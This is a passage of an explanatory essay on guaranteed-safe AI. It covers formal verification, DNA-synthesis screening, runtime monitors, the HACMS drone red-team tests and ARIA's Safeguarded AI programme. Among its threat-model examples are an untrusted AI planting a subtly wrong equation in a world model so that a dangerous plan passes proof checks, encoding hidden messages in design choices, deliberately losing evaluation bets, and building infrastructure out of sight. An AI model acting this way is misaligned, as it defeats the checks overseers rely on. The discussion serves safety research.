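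The difficult question remains, but the committee has to answer it instead of the verifier. If its members approve a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. They would also need to work quickly, because a laboratory that uses AI to design 1,000 new proteins a week would need 1,000 approvals a week. The committee would know less about these proteins than about any natural one.

### How well current screening works

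DNA companies already screen orders, but without guarantees of this kind. According to the open letter, they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Existing methods aren't necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences, according to a summary on Eric Horvitz's page *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, helped lead the best-known test of this weakness.

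In that test, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) examined whether screening software could recognise dangerous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. They found that current software couldn't do so reliably, then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science*, and its co-authors included people who work on screening at DNA companies.

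In an early trial in 2023, virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. After the patches, the software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The two figures may not refer to the same set of sequences, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

The 97 per cent rate applies to sequences that one research team generated and its software judged most dangerous. GlobalSpec adds that these were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would actually behave. Some of the missed sequences might be harmless, and the team may have ranked some dangerous ones too low. The rate could also change as design tools improve. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that several newer screening tools go beyond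 similarity to known pathogens, for instance by predicting what a sequence does. Each tool's developers claim that it can handle AI-designed sequences, but Transformer considers it an open question whether screening can keep up with further advances.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a limit on risk, which a detection rate alone does not provide. Suppose one order in 10 million is malicious and the software misses 3 per cent of malicious orders. Then about 3 orders in a billion are malicious and get through. If malicious orders were 100 times as common, the figure would be 3 in 10 million. The limit therefore depends on how many customers have bad intentions, and no model of molecules can supply that number. This is Knightian uncertainty, and past orders are a poor guide if AI systems make biological work easier for people who previously lacked the skills.

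A screening tool also needs a low false alarm rate, since a program could detect every dangerous order simply by flagging every order. If a tool wrongly flags one legitimate order in 1,000, 10 million orders produce about 10,000 false alarms for the single malicious order in the example above. Someone has to review them all, and a company under pressure to deliver may be tempted to make the tool less sensitive.

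### Breadth against strength

Of the three claims, engineers could plausibly prove only the one about the fixed list today, and it leaves out every danger that experts haven't listed. Screening for similar function covers many more dangers, but the evidence for it is a detection rate on test sequences. For harm in general, nobody has a proof or a meaningful error rate, because researchers would first have to know which test sequences were harmful.

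Better theorem provers won't remove this trade-off, because the broader claims lack an adequate world model and an agreed specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' example has both problems. Even with a perfect definition of harm, we would still need to predict what an unfamiliar protein does. Someone would also have to decide whether the machine should make the insulin gene, which a perfect simulation of the body wouldn't settle.

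Omohundro's signatures show that a specification can be narrow and still block unknown dangers, if its users accept many refusals. This might suit a machine that makes a few standard products, but it would be a poor fit for a company whose customers mostly order sequences that nobody has made before.

For such a company, the most useful property to prove may be that no order reaches the machine without passing the current screening software. This specification doesn't refer to disease or harm, and the proof wouldn't depend on how good the screening is. The company could install patches like those of Wittmann and colleagues without proving the property again, as long as the patches changed only how the software classifies a sequence. The proof would rule out bugs that let an order skip screening, but biologists and further testing would still be needed to deal with the 3 per cent that the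 screening itself missed.

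## Whether guarantees about the open world are possible

The dispute over DNA is part of a larger one about the open world, meaning any environment where nobody can list all the relevant objects, people and events in advance. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that strong guarantees about such environments are possible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls theirs the two most substantive critiques its author knew of. Neither rejects formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds likes it and wants it among the available safety methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

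### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols and rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could apply to a real machine. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a machine's behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro answers that the fundamental laws are complete for everyday purposes. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity should hold for energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve fewer than 10 electronvolts. A reader objected that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. The reader seems right about what matters for a proof, because engineers have to measure what they can't calculate from exact laws, such as the grip of a tyre.

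In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but someone who doubts that a warehouse robot is safe must still be convinced that the world model matches the warehouse. He thinks this only moves the doubt from the robot to the model. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and arguing why each danger is or isn't real.

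### What a guarantee adds to an estimate

Proponents reply that the guarantee was always conditional and that its conditions are written down. They add, as Martinez Suñe reminded Dickson, that it needn't mean a failure rate of zero. This describes the definition fairly, but it raises the question of how a conditional guarantee differs from a well-argued estimate.

Suppose the robot's engineers prove that the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per shift if their assumptions hold. They also estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that some assumption fails during a shift. The chance of a collision is then at most about 1 in 1,000. A better proof that lowered the first figure to zero would reduce this total by only about 0.1%. The total is an estimate, as Dickson says, and nearly all of it comes from the estimated chance that an assumption fails.

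The proof is still useful because it covers every behaviour the model allows, including combinations no tester would have tried. A proof checker also rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, whereas an informal argument can rely on one without anybody noticing. The engineers therefore know which measurements their conclusion depends on. But the stated assumptions cover only what the model contains. If the model has no forklifts, they won't appear in the proof, and a reviewer who reads every stated assumption may not think of them.

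Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can achieve. About 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The example supports using mathematical models, but Dickson can accept it too, because he describes structural engineers' models as sources of estimates. Engineers use them this way when they add a safety margin.

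A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* praised the plan to monitor systems during operation, but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one depends on assumptions that somebody has to check, so monitoring makes sense. The comment does show how easily people can take "guarantee" to mean more than proponents can deliver. A developer who called a robot "guaranteed safe" would mislead customers unless she also stated the assumptions and the chance that they fail.

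### The lack of examples

Dickson also argues that proving a drone can't hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, even without any worries about advanced AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he says, several examples should come to mind, and none does. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal verification in developing them, but none sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

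Omohundro agrees that the lack of examples is some evidence of big obstacles. But he says verifying systems by hand is so laborious that people have done it only when the stakes were high. He thinks AI could make verification fast and cheap, and that attackers using AI will make it more necessary. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and competition results since then suggest they were nearly right. He also wants engineers to design new systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He expects the transition to be hard and thinks people may die as a result.

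How much this answers Dickson depends on how much of the cost comes from proofs. Suppose a verified controller costs £10 million, with £8 million spent on proofs and £2 million on the world model and specification. If AI systems make proofs 100 times cheaper, the total falls to £2.08 million. If proofs instead account for £2 million and the world model and specification for £8 million, the total falls only to £8.02 million. The first split is more plausible for a cryptographic library, since the specification is short and the environment is another computer. The second seems more plausible for a robot among people.

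In early 2024, ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*. Less than a year after Dalrymple and colleagues' paper appeared, one defender of guaranteed-safe AI conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. The defender added that nobody had promised any for 2024 and that the projects ARIA and others were funding should serve as tests. ARIA has since narrowed its programme to tools and cybersecurity, where success would provide little evidence about guarantees for robots or medicine.

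### Whether the objection applies to every safety method

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

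This argument works against anyone who rejects world models but trusts a few months of testing, because testers also assume that the future will resemble their tests and rarely say how closely. However, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds object mainly to the strength of the claim. They can agree that no method gives certainty and still say that proponents shouldn't promise it.

The reply also uses "world model" in a very broad sense. In discussions of the paper, one defender suggested that even assuming a system will keep receiving the same kind of inputs could count as a simple world model. If so, every safety method has a world model, but this doesn't show that anyone needs the detailed mathematical models that critics consider infeasible.

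Testing and proof can also fail in different ways. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 independent shifts without a collision. If later shifts are like these, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifts. This holds even if nobody thought about the forklifts that cross its path, because they were there during the test. A proof from a model without forklifts would not account for them, but it could cover a new ramp that the robot has never driven on. Both methods rely on assumptions, but the operator learns more by using them together than by using either alone.

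### Systems that talk to people

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* described the approach as suitable for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every way a person might react, and how to write a specification against exploiting people. The critic also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were limited to tasks that people can verify formally.

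A model in which people may react in any way is sound, but it rules out every useful message, as with the chatbot described earlier. A narrower model excludes some reactions, and someone has to justify excluding them.

One proponent largely accepted this in an earlier discussion. He thought the most capable systems should perhaps influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on in advance. A general-purpose chatbot would have to wait until researchers had solved the harder problem of giving AI systems the right values. He suggested robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only through a highly structured script. He also thought that if the approach failed, the most likely result would be a system that does nothing.

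Even a solar-panel robot might communicate through its work. If an AI system designing a mounting frame can choose between two equally good bolt positions at 1,000 places, its choices could encode 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. The proponent wanted to train the system to sample fairly among equally simple designs, because random choices carry no message. His critic answered that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and that closing one channel gives no assurance about the others.

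The exchange makes the approach look more feasible but less general. A guarantee about frames and bolts may be possible for a solar installer, but it would not cover a system that gives advice.

### What a capable agent reveals about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues replied to the objection about chaos by arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, people can also build an accurate world model. A mathematical result supports part of this argument.

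Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone can extract a world model from a sufficiently capable agent by watching its choices. The proof assumes an environment with fixed rules and finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and any of which it can reach from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

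Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate p̂ whose error is limited by

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets and observing its choices, without looking inside its neural network. Suppose we want to know how often a fast turn on the ramp makes the robot skid. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash a green light and then make 100 fast turns with at most 30 skids, or flash a red light and then make 100 fast turns with more than 30. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so we can tell from the colour of the light which one that is. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 30 and find where the choice switches. If it switches near 30, the robot skids on about 30 per cent of turns.

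The bound is much less informative about rare events. The table uses an agent with δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Maximum error with 101 sub-goals | Maximum error with 10,001 sub-goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00047 | 0.000047 |

In the last row, the possible error is 47 times the true probability with 101 sub-goals and almost five times with 10,001. It would fall to the size of the probability itself only if the agent were competent at goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not need to learn rare transitions at all. Safety specifications mostly concern rare events, so the extracted model could be least reliable for the transitions that matter most to verification.

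The assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other state also leaves out irreversible harm, such as a person's death, because the agent cannot return to a state in which that person is alive. The bets require the agent to repeat the same action many times, so they are unsuitable for learning about an accident that must never happen even once.

We can extract the probability of a skid from an agent only if the agent is good at bets about skids. A system that is dangerous because it can steal money or break into computers may be incompetent at most other goals, in which case the theorem gives no bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can extract nothing from an agent if we know only that it is optimal at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action.

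Their experiment suggests that the method can work even when an agent isn't competent at everything. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal length. This is encouraging for interpretability but weaker evidence for a proof, since a planner may exploit the few places where a model with low average error is badly wrong.

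*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and can't see the full state. An agent that randomises must have a δ below one half, because otherwise it could flip a coin between the two sides of each bet, which gives at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also found simpler bets for agents that don't randomise, which compare the chances of two sequences of outcomes. If the robot would rather bet on a skid in one turn than on 22 turns in a row without a skid, but would rather bet on 21 turns in a row without a skid than on a skid in one turn, its chance of skidding in a turn is between about 9.9 and 10.3 per cent.

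The extension applies only to goals about the true state of the world, which an agent may achieve without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, an agent whose camera always shows the same image can predict images perfectly and know nothing about the warehouse. Goals about observations matter because people mostly train and test AI systems on recorded observations. How much an agent must learn when its observations are partly informative is an open question.

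Even a complete extraction would produce only a table of probabilities for states that somebody has already listed. With a million states and ten actions, the table would have 10 trillion entries, too many for people to read. If nobody listed a state for "forklift in the aisle", the table would have no entry for it. An agent with hidden aims could also lose some bets on purpose, and the operator might never find out.

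Dalrymple and colleagues give a separate reason to think readable models are possible. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a model of an environment may be simpler than a skilled agent within it. They say that whether this holds in a given domain is an empirical question. People invented the rules of chess but not the rules that govern how a patient responds to a drug, so chess is a favourable case.

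So the theorem helps counter the claim that accurate models are impossible even in principle. Wherever an agent succeeds at long and varied goals, the environment must be regular enough to model. But the theorem doesn't show that people can obtain a model that is readable and covers rare harms, including irreversible ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem in arguing for training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in, and notes that these environments still lack a general-purpose world model. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, such a simulator would probably be at level 1, a trained black box.

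### Whether help from AI will come in time

Proponents expect AI systems to do much of the modelling, but Dickson doubts that they will help soon enough. Human experts have already spent something like millions of hours on problems such as simulating cells and mapping brains, and the models are still far from what a proof would need. He argues that an AI system that only matched a human expert would add more hours of the same work. In his view, only a superintelligence would make a decisive difference, and by the time one existed, the guarantees would come too late.

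Dickson's figures can also support the opposite conclusion. If 100,000 copies of an expert-level system worked day and night at human speed, they would complete 10 million hours of work in just over four days, and thinking time would no longer be the main constraint. Measurements would remain slow, because observing a drug's effects after five years takes five years. His argument is therefore stronger for models that need new data about people than for those that need mostly calculation.

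ARIA's decisions show how quickly expectations have changed. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that its safety workflow needed, but ARIA cancelled the plan. ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of the necessary capabilities "to come online soon by default", based on the trend across the last four or five frontier models. The accompanying graph was about software research and development, so it supports Omohundro's prediction about proofs and code better than any prediction about models of the physical world.

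In science, Richens and colleagues cite AI systems that solve prediction problems in domains nobody can yet model explicitly. These systems are advances, but a network that predicts a molecule's shape doesn't come with a sound limit on its errors.

Another question is whether the AI systems involved can be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues want to train a theorem prover only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns little about the outside world. This is a sensible precaution for the prover, but it doesn't help with the world model, because a system that models customs delays or human cells needs information about them.

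Omohundro would let an untrusted AI system submit designs together with proofs, which a small trusted program then checks. This is safe only if the untrusted system doesn't also write the world model. Suppose it writes a power-grid model with 1,000 equations that reproduces ten years of records, but one equation is wrong, only during a combination of storm and equipment failure that never occurred in those years. The system could then propose a plan that would be disastrous under those conditions, and its proof would still pass every check because the plan is safe in the model. To catch the error, people or independent AI systems would have to review the equations, which takes much longer than running a proof checker.

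Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the programme would work only with AI systems so good that the programme would no longer matter, but considered parts of it worth saving, especially more secure software. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, though he doubts that this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. He says explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using both. He adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

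### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson asks how a buyer, given a correct proof about a correct model of a machine, would know that the proof applies to the machine in front of her. The circuit board may have a defect or a hidden back door. To find out, she would need the full design and the means to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and that access would create security risks.

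Random sampling is better at finding accidental defects than deliberate ones. If a factory ships 10,000 chips and 1 per cent are faulty, inspectors who dismantle 100 at random have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty chip. If an attacker has altered a single chip and sent it to a chosen customer, the inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

The problem is worse for remote services, because a company can publish a proof about one chatbot and run another, and the user sees only text on a screen. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems would require continuous inspection of hardware, source code and development tools, which he doesn't expect leading AI companies to accept.

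Dalrymple and colleagues claimed that proof certificates would need only minimal trust, and compared them with the verification that made some nuclear treaties possible. The comparison partly supports Dickson, because inspectors who verify such treaties need access to physical sites. A certificate lets parties who distrust each other agree that a theorem is true, but they still have to agree on which machine the theorem describes.

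Their proposed answer is the hardware described earlier, which erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. A chip that still has its key can sign a statement of which program it is running, and a remote user can check that this is the program in the proof. This would reduce Dickson's problem considerably, since inspectors could concentrate on a few chip factories rather than on every data centre. The user would still have to trust those factories, and the signature would not show whether a camera connected to the system had been moved or covered. The company would also need a new proof whenever it changed the program, unless the guarantee depended on a separate component that stayed the same.

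A correct match covers only the machines that take part. One reader suggested that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure underground or away from Earth, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge". His long-term design needs every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that happens the most dangerous. He suggests networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, so that countries could look for hidden systems without spying on each other. He says he doesn't yet understand the dynamics well.

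### What undecidability excludes

Some critics argue that mathematics itself rules out safety proofs. They usually cite the halting problem or Rice's theorem (1953). Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose a checker C could always correctly determine whether a program will ever command the robot to exceed 2 metres per second. We could then write a program D that runs C on D's own code. If C returns "never", D commands 3 metres per second. If C returns "sometimes", D commands nothing. C is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

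A guaranteed-safe design doesn't need such a checker. Its verifier may return "not proved", in which case the operator doesn't run the program. D gets this result, so it never reaches the robot. The drawback is that the verifier also rejects some safe programs. Omohundro responds to the halting problem in a similar way, arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their software for verification. For example, they can require the robot's controller to finish within a million operations every tenth of a second, which removes any doubt about whether it stops.

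Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all, though there are usually far too many, as with the 1,000-bit memory mentioned earlier. A time limit in the specification also avoids undecidability. Whether the robot ever hits anyone may be undecidable in a sufficiently complex world model, but checking whether it does so within 288,000 steps involves finitely many cases if the model allows finitely many outcomes at each step.

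The size of neural networks is a more serious obstacle. A network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so questions about a single output are decidable. But *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that simplifies the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact can be worthless, because it may not hold for the program that runs. In a common computer format, for example, adding 1 to 10 quadrillion and then subtracting 10 quadrillion gives 0 instead of 1.

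Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid much of this by verifying each plan instead of the network that produced it. A plan for the robot's next minute might be 600 speed commands, which a verifier can check without knowing how the network chose them. The check still depends on a model of the floor, the brakes and the people nearby, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can build a good enough model.

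## Restricting the environment and monitoring the model's assumptions

A world model doesn't have to cover the whole world if the machine works in only a small part of it. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which they intend the system to work and its guarantee to hold. For the warehouse robot, the domain might look like this:

| Condition | How the operator enforces or checks it | How it might fail |
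| --- | --- | --- |
| No forklifts in the aisles | A locked gate | Someone props the gate open |
| Loads of at most 100 kilograms | A scale in the robot's platform | The scale drifts |
| A dry floor | A moisture sensor under the robot | The sensor finds the water only when the robot is on it |
| Nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second | Signs and staff training | A visitor runs for the fire exit |

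With the gate, engineers have to keep forklifts out instead of predicting how they behave. But every condition makes the robot less useful. If cleaners leave the floor wet for an hour each morning, the robot can't work during that hour. Conditions can also fail, so engineers need a way to notice when one has failed and something safe for the robot to do next.

### One cycle of a monitored robot

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model's assumptions. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex (2016) derives such a monitor from the same model used in the safety proof.

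The proof shows that if the machine starts in an acceptable state, every state it can reach in the model is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how ModelPlex extends this argument to the machine while it is running. The monitor takes the measured states before and after a step and checks whether the model allows that step. If it does, the proof already covers the new state.

Suppose the robot is moving towards a shelf at speed v, and the shelf is a distance d away. Every T = 0.1 seconds, a controller chooses an acceleration a, and full braking means a = −b, where b is 2 metres per second squared. In the model, the shelf doesn't move, and t seconds after a command the robot's speed is at most v + at. The robot has room to stop if

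d ≥ v²/(2b)

Before a command reaches the motors, the monitor checks that the robot will still have room to stop after carrying it out:

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b)

A tenth of a second later, it checks that the model allows the new speed v′ and the new distance d′:

v′ ≤ v + aT and d′ ≥ d − vT − aT²/2

If both checks succeed, then d′ ≥ v′²/(2b), so the robot again has room to stop. Full braking always passes the first check, because substituting a = −b reduces it to d ≥ v²/(2b), which was already true. A backup controller that can only brake therefore always has an acceptable command.

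One cycle might go as follows:

1. The sensors report a speed of 2 metres per second and a shelf 1.3 metres away. The robot needs 1 metre to stop.
2. The main controller, an unverified neural network, proposes to accelerate by 1 metre per second squared.
3. The monitor calculates that the robot would end up 1.095 metres from the shelf and need 1.1025 metres to stop. It rejects the command.
4. The backup controller brakes. The model now allows a speed of at most 1.8 metres per second and a distance of at least 1.11 metres.
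5. A tenth of a second later, the sensors report 1.79 metres per second and 1.11 metres. The model allows both, so the main controller can propose the next command.

The engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be as complicated as they like. Ammann proposes the same arrangement for automated control of physical systems, with a certificate for the combined behaviour of all three components. The arrangement resembles an older design called Simplex. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the machine's surroundings as well as the controller's commands.

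### When the warning comes too late

Suppose the robot brakes on a wet patch in step 4 and slows by only 0.5 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second its speed is 1.95 metres per second, which is above the limit of 1.8, so the monitor detects the problem at once. But the robot needs 3.8 metres to stop and has only 1.1, so it hits the shelf at about 1.6 metres per second.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) reports that such monitors detect violations of the model as early as possible, in time for the fallback to recover "in the model". Early detection doesn't help on the wet patch, because the fallback relies on the braking assumption that has just failed.

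The robot could test its brakes earlier by braking briefly five metres from the shelf. It would then detect the poor grip with 4.8 metres left, needing 3.8 to stop. However, the floor might be dry five metres from the shelf and wet at one.

Imprecise sensors delay the warning further. If each distance reading can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 10. The sliding robot takes almost 0.4 seconds to get 10 centimetres closer to the shelf than the model allows, so distance readings alone can't confirm before then that the model's assumptions have failed. A speed sensor is usually quicker, but one that counts wheel turns will report that the robot has stopped if the wheels lock, even while the robot is still sliding.

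Making the monitor more sensitive causes false alarms. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, a robot that checks ten times a second would stop needlessly about three times per eight-hour shift. The staff might then be tempted to switch the monitor off.

### Machines that can't simply stop

The warehouse robot can stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't. Its backup controller has to fly and land it, which is a much harder task, and engineers have to verify that the controller can do this from every state in which it might take over. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the natural fallback is a team of human operators, who may be out of practice. A chatbot can always stop responding, but this doesn't undo advice it has already given.

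When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, the descent took about seven minutes and a radio signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could intervene. Even a complete proof about the lander's software wouldn't have covered the parachute, the heat shield or the Martian wind, for which engineers had to rely on tests and simulations.

Driverless taxis also use restricted domains and fallbacks, but without a proof for the whole car. Companies limit them to mapped areas, and the car is supposed to stop safely when it can't continue. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, but then tried to pull over as a fallback and injured her by dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the robotaxi had failed to recognise that she was.

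Researchers have verified parts of the driving task. *Slow Down, Move Over* starts from a verified version of responsibility-sensitive safety, the expert-built driving model described earlier. That model usually permits a range of actions, and the paper narrows the range to a single action at each moment. The resulting controller inherits the safety proof because it takes only actions that the original rules permitted. The paper notes that it remains open whether the model represents useful real driving and whether the software in the car follows it. As of 2026, the public case for driverless taxis still rests mainly on miles driven and simulations rather than on proofs of this kind.

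### Limiting how long a machine runs

Engineers can also limit how long a machine runs before someone rechecks the model's assumptions about it. Suppose new brakes slow the robot at 2.2 metres per second squared, and wear reduces this by at most 0.02 per hour. The assumed minimum of 2 then holds for at least ten hours, so one inspection before each eight-hour shift is enough, provided the mechanic restores the brakes to 2.2 each time.

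Stopping more often doesn't help if nobody repairs or learns anything during the stops. With an error probability of one in a million per step, confidence falls to 75 per cent over an eight-hour shift, whether the robot runs without a break or restarts every hour.

### Drones that a red team couldn't hijack

The strongest practical evidence for verified software in moving machines comes from DARPA's HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots.

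First, a red team of professional attackers spent six weeks looking for weaknesses in the original vehicles and found serious ones in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved three properties:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
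- The quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller.

The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, and failed to break in.

In the next phase, the researchers added the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers had proved that the code meets its specification, that the compiled program matches the code, and that the kernel can prevent programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other. The proof took 11 person-years, and the developers spent another nine on tools and methods.

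The researchers put the essential software in one partition and Linux with an unverified camera application in another. They gave the red team full control of the Linux partition. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The attackers couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt either aircraft. In a separate flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

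The last phase added a monitor that overrides other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Malware from a dishonest maintenance worker or a tampered camera couldn't make the helicopter leave.

The programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The third property covers only messages that arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio. None of the three properties concerns the weather, so a gust of wind could still crash the quadcopter.

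Fisher led HACMS, so this account comes from the people responsible for it. Six weeks of failed attacks also don't prove that no attack exists. Still, the comparison is persuasive because the same red team had broken into every original vehicle in the same amount of time.

### When the hardware breaks the assumptions

CompCert, another verified program, translates C programs into machine instructions, and its developer proved that the translation preserves their meaning. Fisher and colleagues recount how John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of computing time, Regehr's tool did not find the kind of errors in CompCert's verified core that it had found in the corresponding parts of all the other compilers.

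Later discoveries showed that processors and memory chips can violate the assumptions too. In 2014, researchers reported that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2018, others disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system. A kernel with a valid proof of confidentiality can still leak secrets on such a processor, because the proof assumes that the hardware blocks such reads. A runtime monitor may miss the leak, since reading a secret needn't change anything the monitor observes.

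### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI was to demonstrate guarantees in safety-critical domains such as energy networks and clinical trials. The plan also had a political aim. Ammann recalls that successful demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI system act only with a verified guarantee.

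The programme had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA had planned to run the main phase of the machine-learning strand from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped the selection process. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools.

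ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though it let first-phase projects finish. One of these studies pharmaceutical supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, the project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

The revised thesis of May 2026 put cybersecurity first, and a £20 million call for proposals followed. Ammann's call offered to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and one red team to attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and verifying, one for attacks and one for review.

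The call's first deadline was 1 July 2026. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, according to Ammann's programme page. The page doesn't list the teams or the size of each award. Work was due to start on 1 September and the first round of attacks in mid-October, so it is too early to judge the results. The call is still open to new blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026.

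Some work on modelling theory also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Capucci's and Myers's projects as active and Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed.

### The reasons ARIA gave

Ammann gives two reasons for the programme's new direction. AI improved faster than expected, which made the machine-learning funding more useful elsewhere. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

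The two reasons are connected. According to Ammann's programme page, the physical demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan rested on the assumption that AI systems with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper offers little protection against an attacker who can use an equally capable system without one, but secure software helps whichever system the attacker uses.

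There is only weak evidence that ARIA also found the open world too hard to model, and ARIA doesn't say that it did. ARIA cancelled the second phase of physical applications before it began, so that phase can't have failed. Ammann still hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But Dalrymple told ARIA that he preferred information technology partly because its feedback loops are much faster, so the slowness of physical work did play a part. The 2024 idea of large-scale physical demonstrations remains mostly untested.

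### Why software is easier to model

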